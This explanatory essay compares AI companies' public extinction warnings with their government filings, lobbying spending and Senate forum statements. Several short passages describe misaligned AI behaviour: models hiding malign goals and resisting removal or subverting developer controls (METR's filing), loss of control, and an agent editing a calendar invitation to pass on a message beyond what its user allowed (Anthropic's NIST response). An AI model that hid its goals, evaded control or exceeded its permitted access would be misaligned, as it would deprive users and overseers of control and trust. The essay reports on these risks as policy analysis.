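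Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded on X that "this doesn't seem great", and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. Kwon called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation", and OpenAI told Lapowsky that its lawyers, not Lehane, were in charge of them. Achiam's comment is good evidence that a senior employee could publicly disagree with how the company treated its political opponents. He did not discuss what OpenAI had told the White House seven months earlier.

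Employees pressed Lehane more directly at a tense meeting in May 2026, asking him to clarify OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had supported with $25 million. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the company soon published a post distancing itself from the fund. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, welcomed the post and said he disliked many things he had heard about the fund. Shantanu Jain, another researcher there, was pleased that staff could now show congressional aides a statement that no outside group spoke for OpenAI.

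Staff had also objected to OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. In the following weeks, OpenAI withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill. Other pressures could have caused this, but researchers may be able to change policy when they know what the policy team is doing.

### Mark Brakel's warning to technical staff

Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, gave a short talk to AI researchers in mid-2025 called *The White House AI Action Plan*. He told them that technical staff at an AI company "might not be fully aware" of what its government relations team did each day.

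Brakel described three lobbying tactics. He said companies distract officials with lesser matters, such as training more ventilation engineers for data centres. They exaggerate by presenting almost any government action as surrender to China. They also undermine the states by warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", which he called code for preventing state laws. He asked researchers to demand that companies bring their statements in Washington closer to what they say on podcasts about massive risks.

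Brakel is an advocate, and he called his list of what the plan should contain his "personal bias perspective". The list included a moratorium on AI systems that replicate or improve themselves. He offered no survey or internal document to show what technical staff knew. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also published their filings by then, so any employee could have read them. Few probably did, since machine-learning engineers have little reason to read 15 pages about export controls and gas turbines.

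Brakel's examples also don't clearly separate the lobbyists from the people who give warnings. He cited Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example of exaggeration about China. If he was right, the China argument at Anthropic came from the founder and the lobbyists repeated it. Brakel said the companies had "little other choice" because they act in their shareholders' interests, and he didn't accuse the lobbyists of acting on their own.

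Some of these critics are also linked by funding. Lapowsky disclosed that the Future of Life Institute has funded both Encode and the publisher of Transformer, the newsletter that ran the profile. Agreement among these three groups is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected, but the funding doesn't make their reports false, and OpenAI's own staff made several of the complaints.

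### Lobbying budgets

Consultation filings are a small part of what the companies tell officials. The companies now use far more lobbyists, and spend far more on lobbying, than they did a few years ago. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.11 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, both company records. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reports that Anthropic, which had just registered to lobby, spent at least $50,000 in the same months of 2023. Its quarterly spending has grown as much as about fortyfold in three years.

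The larger companies were already spending much more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.1 million and Google $3 million in that quarter of 2023. Google still regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

The watchdog group POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. The amounts on the companies' own disclosure forms add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia reporting its spending under a definition from the tax code, while the other two use the one in the lobbying law.

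These budgets matter for authorship because a large department can produce text without much help from a founder. In 2023, Anthropic was small enough that its founders could easily have known every policy document it sent out. By 2026, it was lobbying on subjects including children's online safety, export controls and electricity bills, and few chief executives would read every paper on all of them. In September 2026, Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that OpenAI was hiring policy staff too. If the division explanation is right, the gap may widen as the departments grow, even if nobody intends it to.

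Having founders lead on policy has not meant less lobbying. *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. Over the first nine months of the year, Anthropic spent about $5.6 million, roughly 50% more than OpenAI.

Direct lobbying is also cheap compared with election spending. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025) report in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Leading the Future had raised over $100 million by November 2025, and that Meta had pledged "tens of millions" to one of its own two political funds. The Brockmans' $25 million would have paid for about four years of OpenAI's federal lobbying at its third-quarter rate.

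Lobbying disclosures list the subjects discussed but not the arguments made. OpenAI reported that it had discussed cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. The form would look the same whether an OpenAI lobbyist had told a senator's aide that AI could kill everyone or had talked only about China.

### A chief executive can overrule a policy team

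Division inside a company can explain an omission, but the chief executive is still responsible for what the company sends to the White House. Altman didn't need to supervise Lehane closely to notice that a 15-page filing, based partly on his own essay, left out the risk of AI escaping human control. Two months later he repeated parts of the filing to the Senate under his own name. He had also let Lehane, a political strategist who had helped him through the worst crisis of his career, take over policy from Makanju, and he would have had a good idea of what kind of filings would follow.

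Companies can also change a policy text quickly when their leaders want to. Anthropic, for example, backed away from parts of its draft bill within weeks of the leak. But none of the four companies seems to have gone back to the White House in 2025 to add a warning that its staff had left out.

Brockman is an even harder case for the division explanation, because he is on both sides of the gap. He co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 post on superintelligence and existential risk. In September 2026 he signed President Trump's voluntary safety accord for OpenAI, and in November he and Altman wrote that an extremely advanced AI might be beyond human control. Yet he also helped fund Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and is spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds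 opposes curbs* (2026).

OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity, and Greg Brockman has written that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". Someone can fear AI and still think most proposed laws are bad, so his donation doesn't prove his warnings are insincere. The *New York Times* reported that the couple backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million. But Brockman both gave the warnings and helped give the money, with no separate policy team involved. From December 2026, he was also due to supervise OpenAI's new head of corporate affairs, Jill Hazelbaker, whose job includes explaining AI to the public, according to Forlini.

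The division explanation works best for Google. Hassabis ran a laboratory inside a much larger company, and Google's policy staff did not work for him, so he could not have ordered them to add a paragraph on misalignment. Sundar Pichai could have, because he was in charge of both the policy department and the laboratory. Pichai has himself called the risk of AI destroying humanity pretty high. If Google's filings and its scientists still describe different dangers, he is best placed to decide which description the government receives.

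## Could the gap come from the questions asked, a change of mind or insincere warnings?

None of these three explanations accounts for the whole gap. The wording of a government's question seems to affect which dangers a company mentions, but OpenAI and Anthropic avoided the word "extinction" even when senators asked about doomsday. Altman's public warnings softened for about two years and then became graver again, while OpenAI's filings stayed mild. Insincerity is the hardest explanation to test, because honest and dishonest companies could both warn the public and say little to officials.

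### Was extinction off the subject?

The AI Action Plan RFI asked how to sustain American dominance, and the National Science Foundation encouraged respondents to suggest "concrete AI policy actions". A company could fairly say that it discussed export rules and power lines because they call for policy actions, and left out the chance of extinction because it isn't an action. If that explains the omissions, we would expect other serious respondents to have left extinction out too, and the companies to have raised it when a government asked about extreme risks.

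Several respondents did raise the risk, or something close to it. METR, a non-profit that grew out of the ARC team that tested Anthropic's early models, did so in one sentence of its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary of its submission. It said that AI systems would plausibly end up with "unintended and/or malign goals", hide them and resist attempts to remove them. It then gave the kind of answer the White House had asked for, listing actions that followed from this risk, such as formal standards for measuring whether a model can subvert its developer's controls.

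The campaign group ControlAI was far blunter. Its six-page *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) argued that AGI threatened "the survival of the entire human race", and that if companies rushed ahead, "we will all be dead". ControlAI wanted to require a licence for anyone using more than 10^25 operations to train a model, a tenth of the threshold that Anthropic had suggested for registration in 2023. But it also wrote for its audience, saying that narrower kinds of AI were compatible with President Trump's policy of dominance and that a treaty on AI risk could be "the biggest deal in human history".

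Other safety groups adapted their language too:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about extinction, told officials that AI poses existential risks. According to MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, it added that its proposals would be worth adopting whatever they thought of that risk.
- The Future of Life Institute, in *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, presented loss of control as a threat to the presidency and asked for mandatory "off-switches".
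- The lobbying arm of the group behind the 2023 extinction statement wrote of staying "ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology", in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*.

Even Davis, a private citizen, asked in his one-page warning for proper funding for the AI Safety Institute and mandatory reporting of large training runs.

A respondent could therefore answer the question and still include the warning. But most of these organisations exist to talk about AI risk, so their answers don't show that a company would naturally have thought of extinction when asked about American dominance.

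*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the think tank IFP, used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the 721 responses most likely to contain substantive ideas. Of these, 605 concerned gathering evidence about AI's risks, three times as many as concerned export controls. The developers of the most advanced models tended to avoid the subject more than other organisations did, although Anthropic asked for government testing. IFP counted every kind of AI risk, so the 605 aren't warnings of extinction, but they show that risk was an ordinary subject for respondents to this call.

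### What companies said when asked about doomsday

On 6 December 2023, the Senate held a private forum called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) set aside the first hour for AI's long-term risks. Participants could submit statements of up to five pages beforehand. Extinction was clearly on topic, although these statements were not consultation filings.

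Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. The two companies were much more restrained. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, used the phrase "catastrophic risk" repeatedly but never said how many people a catastrophe might kill. He named four priorities: persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and "model autonomy". He wanted to move the discussion "beyond hypothetical scenarios" to measurement, which is a respectable scientific reason to avoid talking about extinction, because nobody can measure it in advance.

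Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan went further in his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), where he defined catastrophic risks as those where a model could directly cause "large-scale devastation", either through misuse or by acting autonomously against its designers' intent. He also told the senators that Anthropic's safety policy might require the company to pause training. But he said twice that current systems were not an imminent concern, and that making AI safe might turn out to be easy. This was a weaker warning than Amodei had given a Senate subcommittee five months earlier, when he said AI might threaten humanity, even though the forum had asked a more direct question.

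NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), issued under the Trump administration, is a better test of whether the questions asked explain the gap, because it covered misaligned models. Anthropic's response of 9 March 2026 discussed misalignment at length, unlike its AI Action Plan filing a year earlier.

It gave the example of an agent with no access to email that passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. The agent hasn't been hacked and is pursuing the user's goal, but in a way the user never meant to allow. Anthropic complained that NIST's existing guidance had no category for this kind of failure. It pointed out that a 2024 draft had named misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI, but NIST had removed the passage from the final version. President Biden was still in office then, so the Trump administration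 wasn't responsible for the deletion.

Anthropic therefore described misalignment to this administration when it was asked a relevant question. That is the best evidence for the scope explanation, although the company had also had another year to study how agents fail. But its examples were deleted emails and leaked salaries, and it did not mention extinction. NIST had also asked how the threats were likely to change, and Anthropic answered that attackers would find agents more worth targeting as companies gave them more access. It did not discuss what a misaligned agent might do once it was much more capable, though Amodei had published a long essay about that danger in January. A long discussion of human survival would have been out of place in a response about security, but Anthropic could reasonably have included a sentence on it.

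### Altman's changing warnings

The leaders may have come to think the danger was smaller. If so, the filings left out the risk of extinction because the companies no longer believed in it, and comparing them with the 2023 statement is unfair. This explanation is most plausible for Altman. Garrison Lovely, who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, collected many of Altman's remarks from before 2025 and concluded that he had begun to play down the risk of extinction as OpenAI got closer to profit.

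| Date | Setting | Altman's wording |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Blog post | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
| June 2015 | Public remarks | AI will "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but there will be "great companies" first |
| May 2023 | Senate, then the extinction statement | "Significant harm to the world"; two weeks later, "risk of extinction" |
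| November 2023 | Interview | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" |
| September 2024 | *The Intelligence Age* | Extinction absent; the only downside he specifies is disruption to jobs |
| February 2025 | *Three Observations* | Some unspecified "limitations related to AGI safety" |
| November 2025 | OpenAI post, which he shared | Risks of superintelligence are "potentially catastrophic" |
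| November 2026 | Post with Greg Brockman | Even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" |

Some of these remarks conflict less than they seem to. Suppose Altman thought in 2023 that the chance of extinction was 5 percent. He could honestly say that he didn't expect everyone to die and also sign a statement calling the risk a global priority, because a 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people is still an enormous risk. His June 2015 line also sounds partly like a joke.

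The general direction until early 2025 is still clear, and OpenAI's March 2025 filing matched it. But the company's filings of June 2023 and October 2025 were also mild, though each came within two weeks of a much graver public warning. A change in his beliefs can't explain omissions both before the change and after he had apparently reversed it.

Altman's public statements aren't a direct record of his beliefs either. Lovely says AI company leaders may have changed their views as they watched AI develop, but thinks pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators matters more. If Lovely is right, that pressure produced both Altman's hopeful essays of 2024 and early 2025 and the mild filings, so their agreement shows only that Altman and OpenAI were being careful in both places.

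A change of mind explains even less of the gap at Anthropic, because Amodei gave his graver warning within days of the company's March 2025 filing. Lovely describes Amodei's optimistic essay of October 2024 as partly a response to his reputation as a "doomer", so a leader's emphasis can evidently shift a good deal while his beliefs stay the same.

### The case that the warnings are insincere

Critics have accused executives of exaggerating the danger for their own benefit. A different accusation is that executives may be right about the danger but behave as if they weren't.

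Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the first accusation in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. He starts with the cigarette executives who met in New York in 1953 and chose to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives have found a better method, which is to draw attention to a future catastrophe. In his view, this makes documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

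Kayser-Bril's main example is the EU's AI Act. In September 2023, while the law was being negotiated, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act. He also notes that executives including Elon Musk signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause on new models, and that none of them paused.

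The order of events in Brussels fits his theory but doesn't show that the warnings caused the weakening. Many companies and several governments wanted it for ordinary commercial reasons. The letter is better evidence against Musk than against Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who did not sign it.

The companies' filings are a bigger problem for this theory. If executives talk about extinction to distract regulators, the obvious place to do it is in documents that regulators read, but OpenAI and Google left it out of their 2025 filings. Kayser-Bril could reply that officials had already heard the message through the press, as von der Leyen had. Even so, a company trying to distract them would have had little reason to leave it out when they asked for its views.

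Public Citizen, a watchdog group, makes the second accusation. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports the group's response to an open letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and dozens of other companies warned that AI-driven cyberattacks would soon threaten hospitals and water systems. The companies asked governments to pay for better defences. The group's JB Branch said that a threat serious enough to need urgent government action was serious enough to need "binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability".

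His argument assumes that the threat is real, so it is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies invent dangers to distract people. It also concerns cyberattacks rather than extinction. His complaint about the industry's lobbying has force, since companies objected in 2026 to a compulsory government evaluation scheme. It is weaker against OpenAI and Anthropic when applied to mandatory rules in general, because both companies called for such rules that year.

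### Who gains from talk of extinction?

Lovely answers the charge that the warnings are marketing by looking at the rest of the industry. When he wrote, around December 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. If talk of extinction were good for business, their leaders should have joined in, but Musk was the only one of those leaders who said explicitly that AI posed an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AGI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years without such warnings.

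Lovely also cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which reports that Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings at a private meeting in 2014. Zuckerberg was worried that lawmakers would come to think companies like his were dangerous. Martin Casado, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, had a similar worry. He told the Senate's doomsday forum that alarmist predictions could lead to misguided regulation (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023). Neither man seems to have thought the warnings were good publicity.

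But Nvidia and Microsoft were already rich and famous, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic began as small laboratories that needed money and talented researchers. Frightening warnings might help a newcomer with a reputation for safety even if they did nothing for a chipmaker. Altman first warned about AI almost a year before OpenAI was formally founded. He had no AI product to advertise then, but he may already have wanted to recruit people who shared the fear. A commenter on Lovely's article suggested that Altman had used the risk to win support for OpenAI and stopped raising it once safety got in the way of profit. Lovely largely accepted that this was possible, though he guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015.

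Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to mobilise the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children mobilised them most. This counts against the idea that executives chose to warn of extinction for its popular appeal. However, the test measured willingness to act on AI risk, not interest in buying a product or shares. A cynical company might even prefer a warning that attracts attention without leading people to demand new laws.

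### Why the gap alone can't settle it

The gap between a company's interviews and its filings doesn't show whether its warnings are sincere. A company that fears AI could cause human extinction might say so in interviews but leave it out of filings because officials may dismiss it. Another company might do the same without believing the warning, using it in interviews to get attention from journalists and recruits and omitting it from filings because it could lead to strict rules.

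The gap is evidence of insincerity only if insincere companies are more likely than sincere ones to produce it. Suppose someone starts out thinking a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 80 percent of each kind would produce a gap, seeing one should leave that person's estimate of insincerity at 50 percent. If 80 percent of insincere companies but only 60 percent of sincere ones would produce a gap, the estimate should rise only to about 57 percent (0.8 divided by 1.4). Nobody knows the real percentages, but the difference is probably not large, because sincere companies also have good reasons to soften their filings.

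What would separate the explanations is evidence that they predict differently.

| Evidence | If scope is the cause | If beliefs changed | If the warnings are insincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to an official question about the worst plausible outcome | The company names extinction | The company describes a smaller danger and says why its view changed | The answer depends on what the company wants from that official |
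| Private estimates by leaders from the month of the filing | As grave as their public warnings | Lower than their earlier estimates | Much lower than their public warnings at the time |
| Drafts and comments on the filing | Staff cut the warning as irrelevant | Nobody proposed including it | Staff discuss the warning as a way to get publicity or weaker rules |

Most of this evidence is private, but some could come out in lawsuits or congressional investigations. Private estimates would be the most useful, because they would show what leaders thought when they had no audience to impress. The estimates would need dates, since Altman's estimate from 2015 would reveal little about what he believed when OpenAI wrote to the White House ten years later.

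Officials could get the first kind of evidence by asking for it. The Senate forum came close, but although its title mentioned doomsday, nobody had to say what that meant. It would be better to ask each company for its leaders' current estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, and the main way they think it could happen. Asking every year would show whether beliefs had changed. A company could still lie, but it would be making a specific claim to the government that investigators could compare with its private records.
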